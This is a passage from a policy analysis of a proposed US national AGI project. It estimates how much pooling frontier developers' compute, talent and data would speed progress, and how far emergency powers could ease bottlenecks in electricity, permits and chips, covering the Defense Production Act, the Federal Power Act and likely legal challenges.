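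D'Souza and colleagues argue that one test for a program like Warp Speed is whether commercial demand is too weak without it. They think a treatment for Alzheimer's disease fails this test, because any company that found one would earn a fortune without government help. COVID-19 vaccines passed easily. One estimate put the worldwide social value of early manufacturing capacity at $5,800 per course of vaccine, while the United States paid at most $40. Frontier AI may also bring benefits that its developers cannot charge for, but the prospect of profit has been more than enough to start a race to build it.

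That could change if investors lost confidence. A guaranteed government order could then keep an AI company's project going when it would otherwise have stopped, as NASA's contract did for SpaceX. Smaller developers and companies trying unfashionable methods might benefit even when investors are confident. D'Souza and colleagues cite a theory that researchers tend to crowd into the most promising areas and neglect others that may be worth more to society. That theory supports spending public money on alternatives to the big laboratories' methods, as Warp Speed backed mRNA when some scientists doubted it would ever be practical. But most long shots fail, and such a program might take years to affect the frontier.

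Help with supplies looks more useful than money. AI developers depend on chips, electricity and building permits, and a government can give their orders priority or speed up its own approvals. Pfizer's request shows that even a rich company that wants to avoid officials may need their help when materials run short. But priority ratings mostly redistribute existing supplies, as they did for the Manhattan Project. If every frontier developer had the same rating, they would gain at the expense of other customers, not each other. Total supply would grow only if suppliers also had a reason to expand.

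The FDA's part in Warp Speed has no close equivalent in AI. Regulators saved vaccine companies months or years by shortening the reviews that normally separate stages of development. American AI developers do not need a regulator's permission to move between experiments, so a government has much less waiting to remove from the research itself.

A government would also find it harder to specify what it wanted to buy. Warp Speed could order a set number of doses of a safe vaccine by a certain date, and stop when it had them. There is no agreed test for AGI, and a contract for a particular test score might reward a model that was good at little else. Officials could write clearer contracts for specific products, such as a data center that meets a given security standard. Developers may underinvest in security because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A government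 that covered the cost could speed up this work even if the companies already had plenty of money for larger models.

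## How much faster would pooling the companies' compute, talent and data make progress?

The gain from pooling chips is the easiest of a merger's possible gains to estimate, because researchers can count chips, at least roughly. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would be about 500 times larger than any before their estimate and, by their reckoning, would come about two years ahead of schedule.

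### The Epoch AI estimate

Berg and Ho imagined a project that spent $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP that all of NASA received at the height of Apollo. In a footnote, they calculated how large a single training run that money could buy.

| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30 percent more computing each year | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²), or 3.99 | $974 billion of computing at 2025 prices |
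| Share spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Speed per dollar of Nvidia's H100 chip, in 16-bit arithmetic | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second |
| Switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast | × 2 | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP a second |
| Share of top speed that chips reach in practice | × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP a second |
| Length of the run, 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

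The result is about 5,700 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Berg and Ho give the figure as about 10,000 times.

They also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers and adding up the chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The FLOP figure looks a little high, since 27 million H100s at the speeds in the table would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to the headline figure. By this method, most of the money would not be new, because American customers were already on course to spend around $230 billion a year on AI hardware. The project would be faster mainly because it used everybody's chips for one purpose.

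A smaller budget would not cause a long delay. A budget on the scale of Apollo alone, $122 billion a year, would halve the compute in the training run. The compute in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so halving it amounts to a delay of six months.

The claimed two-year lead depends on how fast the companies would have progressed on their own. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to be possible by 2030 if trends continued. When Berg and Ho wrote, the largest model was xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, trained with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from there, a company would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 and 3 × 10²⁹ in late 2029. A project that finished at the end of 2027 would be between 15 months and two years ahead.

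### What a merger adds by itself

Berg and Ho give a separate figure for merging the companies without any extra money or electricity. The merged project would have four to five times the compute of the largest existing one, which they value at about a year. The formula is:

years gained = log(increase in compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

With fourfold growth, four times the compute is worth exactly one year, and five times is worth 14 months.

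The project gains that year only once. Suppose the largest developer has 1 unit of compute today and quadruples it every year, to 4, 16 and 64. A merged project that starts with 4 units and grows at the same rate will have 16, 64 and 256 on the same dates, so it is always one year ahead. With no more rivals to absorb, it could extend that lead only by growing more than fourfold a year, which would require more chips.

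Two years of fourfold annual growth is a factor of 16, and the merger accounts for a factor of four or five. The remaining factor of three or four has to come mostly from chips that would otherwise serve customers or belong to companies outside the frontier.

### Who has the compute

Newer figures slightly lower the estimated benefit of the merger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five American developers had at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

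| Developer | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The best estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's total, so pooling would gain about 11 months. If Google DeepMind is at the top of its range, it is the largest developer, and the pool would be only 2.8 times its compute, a gain of about nine months. Merging just OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would gain about eight months.

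A new project could use the pooled chips for separate experiments long before it could use them all for one enormous training run. The developers use chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and engineers have to adapt training software before it runs well on a different kind.

Companies are also already pooling some of their compute by renting it to each other. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The more chips the leading developer can rent from its rivals, the less it would gain from merging with them.

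A government could also take chips that the frontier developers don't use. At the end of 2025 the world probably had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and the five developers used less than half. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. If that share holds for chips in operation, those five owners have about 11 million, or 6.5 times as many as OpenAI uses. Taking them all would be worth about 16 months of progress. But those chips also run other companies' software and Instagram's recommendations, and about half of Google's serve its cloud business.

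Part of this larger gain would fade. OpenAI has quadrupled its compute each year while the world's total has tripled, so it has grown partly by taking a bigger share. A project that already had nearly all the world's compute could grow only as fast as factories made new chips, while the private companies it replaced would have kept increasing their share for several more years.

### What state money would still add

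Private spending has overtaken the budget that Berg and Ho gave their national project. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists the capital spending planned for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The four companies' plans total as much as $740 billion, or $828 billion with SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

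The four companies plan to spend $740 billion, about 2.3 percent of American GDP, which was running at $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because some of the $740 billion is unrelated to AI and some will be spent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 70 percent of such spending takes place in the United States, which would be 1.6 percent of GDP, still four times the peak of either program. In a Columbia Business School article, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI infrastructure spending to average about 2.8 percent of GDP during the current buildout, a larger share than railroads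 took at their peak.

By Berg and Ho's formula, $740 billion would buy a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming one year's improvement in chips. They expected a national project to need three years of spending to reach that size. The actual run would probably be smaller, since companies spend a good deal on warehouses and offices, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 instead of falling. Even so, a single company may soon match their national project. If OpenAI keeps quadrupling its compute, it will have about 28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, compared with the project's 27 million. OpenAI's own forecast for its data centers suggests slower growth, to perhaps 20 million.

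Suppose the federal government now added funding on the scale of Apollo, 0.4 percent of GDP or $130 billion a year, and spread it across the industry. Total spending would rise by about 18 percent. An 18 percent increase in compute equals about six weeks of progress under the formula above.

The same money would do more if it all went to one project. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a project with $130 billion a year to rent chips could easily outbid it. Suppose the five developers together spend 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, or $175 billion. Adding $130 billion to a merged project would then raise its compute by about three-quarters and gain another five months. But chips are already scarce, so much of the money would be spent taking them from other customers or paying higher prices for them.

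Government money would matter more if the boom ended. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all but Microsoft spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and worries about this spending helped cut the value of Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion in one day. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading developers use up the spare chips, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Investors may not pay for that, and it is far from certain that Congress would.

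### Chips that serve customers

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training, and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for its roughly one billion users. A developer with that split could double its research compute by no longer serving customers. If research compute grows fourfold a year, that doubling would otherwise take six months. If all five developers split their compute the same way, a merged project without customers would have seven times OpenAI's research compute, equal to about 17 months of growth at that rate.

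Any developer could stop serving customers to free up compute without a merger. None does, because customers pay for the next round of chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and a government that shut off such sales would have to replace the money. It would also have to justify taking away tools that hospitals, banks and software companies use every day.

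The project would also lose feedback from users. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, the engineers who led Google's Gemini models say that they need people to use a model to find out where it falls short. A team that relies on standard tests can end up with a model that does well on little besides those tests. A secret project could have government employees try its models, but they would send far fewer complaints than a billion users do.

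### Steps that more chips can't shorten

Before a developer commits hundreds of thousands of chips to a model for months, it does smaller trial runs to find out what will go wrong. Berg and Ho mention this as a weakness in their estimate, and they think it may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort to train than expected.

If each new model is four times larger than the last, a developer needs four or five generations to increase model size 500-fold. If trial runs, training and repairs take eight months per generation, the whole process takes about three years, however many chips the developer has. A merged project could save time by making bigger jumps, as NASA did when it flew the complete Saturn V on the rocket's first launch. But a failed training run could waste months of computing time on most of the country's best chips.

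Pooling would help more with experiments, which researchers can run side by side. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. With more experiments, researchers could find better methods sooner.

But an 11-month gain in compute may bring AGI forward by less than 11 months, because progress also depends on better methods. If compute and methods each accounted for half of progress, AGI would arrive five or six months sooner, plus any time saved by the experiments that the extra compute allowed. Nobody knows the true split, and it may be changing.

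### Researchers and secrets

A merger would also remove duplicated work. Suppose five companies have 100 researchers each, and 60 at each company do the same work as 60 at each of the others. A merged project could assign 60 people to that shared work and free the other 240 for different problems. The number of researchers doing distinct work would almost double, from 260 to 500.

Doubling the effort would probably not double output, because researchers pursue the best ideas first, a larger team spends more time coordinating, and some tasks can't start until others finish. If output grew with the square root of effort, for example, the merged project would get about 40 percent more done. It would also have no more chips per researcher, so a shortage of compute for experiments would still hold it back. Some duplicated work is useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes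 or find a better answer.

Sharing the companies' secrets might help sooner. On the first day of a merger, each team could learn what the others had kept from it, such as a training method that saves a third of the compute or an expensive idea that failed. Learning about the failures could be almost as useful as learning about the successes, since companies rarely publish their failures.

The gain from pooling the companies' secrets, like the gain from pooling their chips, would come only once and is hard to estimate. The leading developers are within months of each other, so probably none has a secret that would save the others years of work. Several secrets could be worth more together than any one alone, but some would be different solutions to the same problem, and others would work only with one company's chips or software. Staff who change jobs also take many ideas with them, so rivals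 may already know the most valuable ones.

### Data

Pooling would add little public data, because most developers already train on much the same web pages, books and computer code. The useful additions would be private data: records of how people use each company's products, material that companies have licensed or paid experts to write, and the practice tasks on which models learn to write software or use a computer.

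A larger model needs more data to make good use of its compute. By a common rule of thumb, the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so 3.5 times the compute calls for nearly twice the data. If suitable text is running short, a merged project could use the five companies' private data to keep making progress when a single company would have stalled. The Gemini leaders say they are disappointed by the progress in reducing how much data models need in order to learn, which suggests that new data would be valuable.

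The government might not be able to use all of the companies' data. Companies promise business customers not to train on their files, and publishers license their work to a particular buyer. Congress could override some of these agreements, but people might then stop typing anything sensitive into a chatbot.

### What happened when Google merged its laboratories

In April 2023 Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", Fortune (2023) reported. Jeff Dean, who had been leading Google's AI research, says he had argued for it in a memo because Google's compute was divided among teams building similar models, and its best ideas were spread among people who weren't really working together.

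People give the same reasons for a national project, and the merger seems to have helped. The first Gemini models came out that December. A year after the merger, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the merger had helped speed up Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world in November 2025, according to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

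But Pichai and Dean were judging their own decision, and nobody knows how well two separate laboratories would have done. Google was also buying far more chips at the same time. If the two groups had equal compute before the merger, combining them would have doubled what a single project could use, the same gain as six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. Google took another two and a half years to reach the top, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

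The merger also took time. Pichai didn't move the remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind until a year after the first announcement. The main offices were in time zones eight hours apart, and the two groups worked differently. A former engineer told WIRED, in a passage quoted in 94040's *Google*, that Dean let people "do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army".

This should have been an easy merger. Both groups already belonged to Google, used its chips and reported to the same chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have different owners, different software and a long rivalry, and their staff could refuse to join.

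Google's success may not have lasted. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day, and Dean and three other senior engineers left to start a company. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had no chance of building the best model again and blamed a slow, bureaucratic culture. They were too pessimistic, as Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models. Their complaint about compute is harder to dismiss. They estimate that Google is selling more than 20 percent of the AI chips it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main rivals.

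Google's merger of its AI laboratories put their researchers under one manager, but it didn't settle whether the researchers or the company's cloud customers should get the chips. A government that merged all the developers would face the same dispute, and would also have to consider the needs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers.

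## What could emergency powers do about electricity, permits and chips?

American law already lets the president put one customer's order for chips or electrical transformers ahead of everyone else's, without first merging any companies. Officials can also keep old power stations running and shorten environmental reviews. Such orders work quickly when scarce goods already exist and only have to go to a different buyer. Increasing the supply means building factories, power plants and transmission lines, which takes years even with the president's backing.

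### The waits

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported. The agency finds that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory are holding back growth. Companies have planned far more data centers in Texas and Northern Virginia than the grid can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to be built.

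The waits below are approximate. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and they vary a lot between regions and manufacturers.

| Bottleneck | Typical wait | Power that might shorten it | What an order could do quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | About five years for a new power plant; up to seven for a large data center in Northern Virginia | Federal regulation of grid operators | Move a project up the queue |
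| Generation | About five years for a plant larger than 3 gigawatts | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Keep an old plant open |
| Gas turbines | Three to seven years | Defense Production Act | Give one buyer another's turbine |
| Large transformers | Two to three years | Defense Production Act | Give one buyer another's transformer |
| Environmental review | A little over two years for a full federal study | Emergency procedures; federal land | Cut the review to weeks |
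| Chip packaging | Two years or more for a new plant | Defense Production Act, for companies in American jurisdiction | Redirect finished chips |
| Memory for AI chips | Three to four years for a new factory | Defense Production Act, for companies in American jurisdiction | Redirect finished chips |

Environmental review is mostly procedure, so officials can cut it by order. Grid connection is partly procedure, since engineers have to study each project before it connects, but many projects also need new power lines. Packaging joins the processor and the stacks of fast memory that an AI chip needs.

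### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act has three titles still in use. Title I lets the president make a company accept a defense contract and fill it before its other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials across the civilian market. To do that, the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't be met any other way without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause real hardship (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

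Title III lets the government help companies produce more through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. Subsidies and purchases for a single shortage need an act of Congress once they total more than $50 million, although the president can waive that requirement in a declared emergency. Title VII lets the government sponsor agreements among companies, with some protection from antitrust suits. Rival AI developers could use such an agreement to plan their power supplies together without merging.

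A president could probably use the Defense Production Act for an AI project. Congress has broadened the Act's definition of national defense over the years and has designated energy as strategic and critical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

So far the Trump administration has mostly used Title III to address the electricity shortage. In 2026 the president declared transformers, transmission lines and natural gas capacity essential to national defense, which made them eligible for a $1 billion fund that Congress had created the year before. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department offered up to $50 million toward a two-year project that should add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. The department also set aside up to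 $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Officials announced several of the projects alongside Republican candidates in close races, so the choice of projects may not reflect what AI developers need most.

The fund is also small next to the spending of the industry it might help. The four largest American data center builders plan to spend $1 billion about every twelve hours in 2026.

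AI would have to compete with other uses of the Act. In June 2026 President Trump used it to increase weapons production because the war with Iran had strained US munitions stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

### A law that expires in days

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but most of its powers end on December 11 unless Congress extends them. Congress last gave it a long renewal in 2018. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress has since extended them for months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the extension to September 30, 2026, and the text of the latest extension is in the Congressional Record (2026).

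During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot sign new priority-rated contracts. They can arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A short lapse would therefore do little harm to a project that had already signed its main contracts, but it could stop a new project from starting.

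The latest extension came in a stopgap spending law that bars the Pentagon from using the law's money to start new production or raise production rates, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress was discussing another stopgap in late November, and the White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programs, Rosenberg (2026) reports in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. A national AI project would need an exception too, or have to wait for a full-year budget.

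A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use priority ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That might restrain a president very little, since Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office. The bill's time limit matters more. The president could control a material's general distribution in the civilian market for one year, with an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Berg and Ho's imagined national project buys chips for three years, about twice that long.

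### Keeping old power stations open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections during a war or an emergency such as a sudden electricity shortage. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

The department's best-known use of this power involved the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years arranging to close it in 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved replacements that were expected to supply more electricity, more cheaply and cleanly, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). In May 2025, days before the closing date, the department ordered the plant to stay open.

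Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and public interest groups sued. On September 11, 2026, the court threw out the order, finding that the department's idea of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Two months later the department issued its seventh order for the same plant. By then the owner had spent more than $300 million to keep it open, according to Walton (2026), *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

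This power works fast, since the plant never closed. The courts took more than fifteen months to rule on an order that lasted three. But the order only preserved electricity that the region already had. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) contrasts this with the wartime crises of the early twentieth century, when the federal government built new power supplies as well as managing existing ones.

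An emergency order can also take electricity away from data centers. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used section 202(c) to let grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites, to protect the supply to other customers.

Section 202(c) does little to help a new data center get a permanent grid connection. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, to speed up connections for very large users. Eight months later, in June 2026, the commission told regional grid operators to fix their own rules, which was less than the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The operators still had to make those changes.

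### Permits and federal land

Federal agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. In April 2025 the Interior Department, relying on the energy emergency, said it would finish these reviews for many energy and mining projects in 14 or 28 days. The next month it approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review.

Data centers have less to gain from federal emergency procedures. Most are on private land and need no federal environmental study, although the pipelines and power lines that serve them sometimes need one. Data centers usually need zoning approval from a local government and, if they burn gas on site, an air permit from a state or local agency. The federal procedures do not replace either of these.

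The government can avoid local zoning by using its own land. In July 2025 President Trump told agencies to make federal sites available for data centers and to exempt more of the work from full review. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge. It had aimed for data centers on its land to start operating by the end of 2027, nearly two and a half years after it chose the sites, even though it picked them partly because they already had power lines nearby. By contrast, xAI opened its first Memphis data center in about four months, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. It ran them before the county had issued permits, and local groups threatened to sue.

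### How much electricity would a national training run need?

Berg and Ho thought it would be a while before electricity held back a national project. They estimated that the project's 27 million H100-equivalent chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A server with eight H100 chips draws 10,200 watts | 1,275 watts per chip |
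| × 27 million chips | 34.4 gigawatts |
| × 1.1 for cooling and other overheads | 37.9 gigawatts |
| ÷ about 2.05, because newer chips do more computing per watt | 18.5 gigawatts |
| × 0.4, the share of top speed that chips reach in practice | 7.4 gigawatts |

Reproducing their total requires an efficiency factor of 2.05, which is close to two years of improvement at the 40 percent a year they assume.

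The last step is almost certainly wrong. It treats a chip running at 40 percent of its top speed as if it drew 40 percent of its full power. A chip falls short of its top speed largely because it is waiting for data from memory or other chips, and it keeps drawing most of its power while it waits. Without that step, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts. If servers drew 80 percent of their rated power on average, the figure would be 14.8 gigawatts, twice the original estimate, and the builders would still have to plan for higher peaks.

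The correction weakens Berg and Ho's case that a single site could get enough power. They pointed out that companies had recently planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants for 2027. That covers 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. They also considered expanding two data center projects already under way in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, by taking electricity from nearby plants.

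| Site | Power already planned | Share of the state's capacity needed to reach 7.4 GW | Share needed to reach 18.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 3.4 GW | 3% | 10% |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | 4.5 GW | 6% | 29% |

A government might be able to take 3 percent of Texas's generating capacity without most residents noticing. Taking 29 percent of Pennsylvania's would cause blackouts or require large imports from neighboring states. The International Energy Agency has found that planned data centers already exceed what the grid can support in some places, including Texas. Using 18.5 gigawatts all year would consume 162 terawatt-hours, nearly a third of what all the world's data centers use now.

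Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas plants at about $8 billion. At the same price, 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, a small part of the project's budget. They cite Egypt as proof that a government can move quickly. Siemens and its partners added 14.4 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity there in under three years, finishing in 2018. But Egypt ordered its turbines when manufacturers had spare production capacity. A buyer in 2026 has to join a long queue or take someone else's place in it.

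But the project would not need to put all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho chose a single site as the worst case. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers. Private companies were going to buy and power most of the 27 million chips anyway. If the government left those chips where they were and linked the sites, it would need little extra electricity. Engineers would have to keep a very large training run working over long distances, which could slow it, but they could start without waiting for a power plant.

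### Priority for a very large buyer

A priority rating helped the Manhattan Project partly because the project was small. The four largest American data center builders plan to spend nearly six times as much in 2026, as a share of GDP, as the project did at its peak.

A priority rating moves an order up the queue but doesn't increase the factory's output. Suppose a factory makes 100 large transformers a year and has 250 orders waiting, so a new customer waits two and a half years. A project that needs four transformers and has the top rating gets them all in about two weeks, and everyone else waits two weeks longer. If the project needs 100, it gets the last one after a year, and everyone else waits a year longer. Now suppose that 150 of the 250 orders already belong to AI data centers, and the government rates all of them. The last of those arrives after 18 months instead of 30, and none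 of the other 100 orders is filled until then.

Many of those other customers are electric utilities, which need transformers to connect power plants and replace broken equipment. A government that pushed utilities to the back of the queue could weaken the grid that its data centers depend on. Ratings would do less damage if officials used them as General Leslie Groves did, for a few parts that were delaying nearly finished buildings.

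Chips are the best case for reallocation by government order, because so many are already installed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president could use the Act to claim so much compute that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. That would achieve much of what a merger does without buying any company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Claiming compute also wouldn't increase the supply of chips. The project would gain roughly a year from pooling existing ones, and other users would lose that compute.

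### Suppliers abroad

An American priority rating binds only companies subject to American law. TSMC makes and packages most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the memory in them. The US government could order Nvidia to send its finished chips to a national project, but it could not order TSMC to add a packaging line in Taiwan.

The federal government could pay for more chipmaking capacity at home, and it has begun to. Amkor, an American packaging company with a federal award of up to $407 million, broke ground on a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. Micron started building a memory factory in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first output in 2027. If a president ordered a similar plant today, it would probably not deliver chips before 2029.

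Relying on foreign suppliers also creates a tradeoff between speed and security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including data center executives and former intelligence officers. It warns that American data centers rely on Chinese-made components, which China could use for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. It calls for a new data center with security designed in from the start. A project that used its priority rating to get the next available equipment would finish sooner, but it might install those Chinese-made components.

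### Courts, compensation and neighbors

The president's power to take over private property without Congress's approval is weak. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no law authorized the seizure and Congress had earlier declined to give presidents that power. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action and least when Congress opposes it.

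Berg and Ho write that the Defense Production Act allows the government to requisition resources to generate energy. The Act did let presidents requisition property when it passed in 1950, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. A president can still use Title I to direct what a supplier delivers and to whom. Seizing a power station or a data center would require another law, and without one, courts would probably strike the seizure down, as they did Truman's seizure of the steel mills. An order that stretched an existing law might last much longer, as the Campbell orders have. Developers could also challenge an order aimed at them. That issue arose in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

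Taking chips outright would be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for them. Berg and Ho valued the AI training hardware in the United States at about $99 billion in mid-2025, before the huge purchases of 2026. Priority ratings cost the government much less. It pays for what it orders, and the Act protects a supplier from damages if obeying a rated order makes it late for other customers. Those customers may get no compensation. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the company Omnia, which had lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government took its supplier's entire output during the First World War.

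Local governments and residents can delay a data center even if it has chips, money and federal support. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution, and a national project might be even less welcome if it were secret and employed few local people. Building on federal land avoids county zoning, but power lines and pipelines usually have to cross other people's property. The pipeline that got $42 million under the Defense Production Act is supposed to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, where state officials have opposed it. It had been stalled for years before it got the money.

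## What would a takeover disrupt?

A data center keeps working when its owner changes, but researchers can resign and investors can sell their shares. Many would do so as soon as a takeover looked likely, so some of the disruption would come before the government gained anything from pooling the companies' compute.

### Legal disputes

Lawsuits would probably come first. If the government bought the developers, it would have to pay for them, and Fortune (2026) put the value of Anthropic alone at nearly $1 trillion, about four times what Berg and Ho's imagined national project would spend in a year.

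A dispute over price need not delay the work. Conrail, which the government created to replace bankrupt railroads, began running trains in April 1976. The government didn't settle with Penn Central, the largest of those railroads, until more than four years later.

Ordering a private company to build something could cause more delay. Jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the Pentagon demanding a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that is just as capable but no longer refuses certain military tasks. In this scenario, Anthropic replies that no such product exists and that nobody can specify it, because engineers don't fully understand how training a model to behave well affects its intelligence. It is unclear whether current law lets officials compel a company to make a new product, even one as simple as a mask.

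The government might also have to pull back its own antitrust enforcement. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a response to the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI, pointed out that federal antitrust officials were then investigating Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia and trying to break up Google. Merging the leading developers would have created a far larger concentration than any of those cases aimed to prevent.

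### Departures

A government can seize chips, code, data and the weights of a finished model, which are the numbers that training produces. Jhallard argues that it can't seize what the staff know but have never written down. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands, and promising training runs fail and need careful analysis. People who have seen many such cases make better guesses about what to try next. Jhallard expects that without them, a seized model would quickly lose its value, falling behind the best commercial models within about three months.

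In jhallard's scenario, the slowdown starts before anyone leaves. People stop working late and write memos to protect themselves, and jobs take twice as long. Then three or four senior researchers resign within a month. Managers have to reorganize their teams, which slows work that had nothing to do with the government. Companies can't easily stop researchers from leaving, since California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

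Jhallard calls the scenario a thought experiment with invented details, and its setup favors a bad outcome. The government pressures one unwilling company and leaves its rivals alone, so staff and customers have somewhere better to go. If the government took over every American frontier developer at once, researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier would have fewer alternatives. Researchers could still go abroad, join a smaller company or retire, and jhallard says a surprising number of the most important ones could afford to retire.

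Government pay looks like an obvious reason to leave.

| Pay | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Top of the main federal pay scale, 2026 | $197,200 |
| Most that the government normally reimburses a contractor for one employee, 2025 | About $670,000 |
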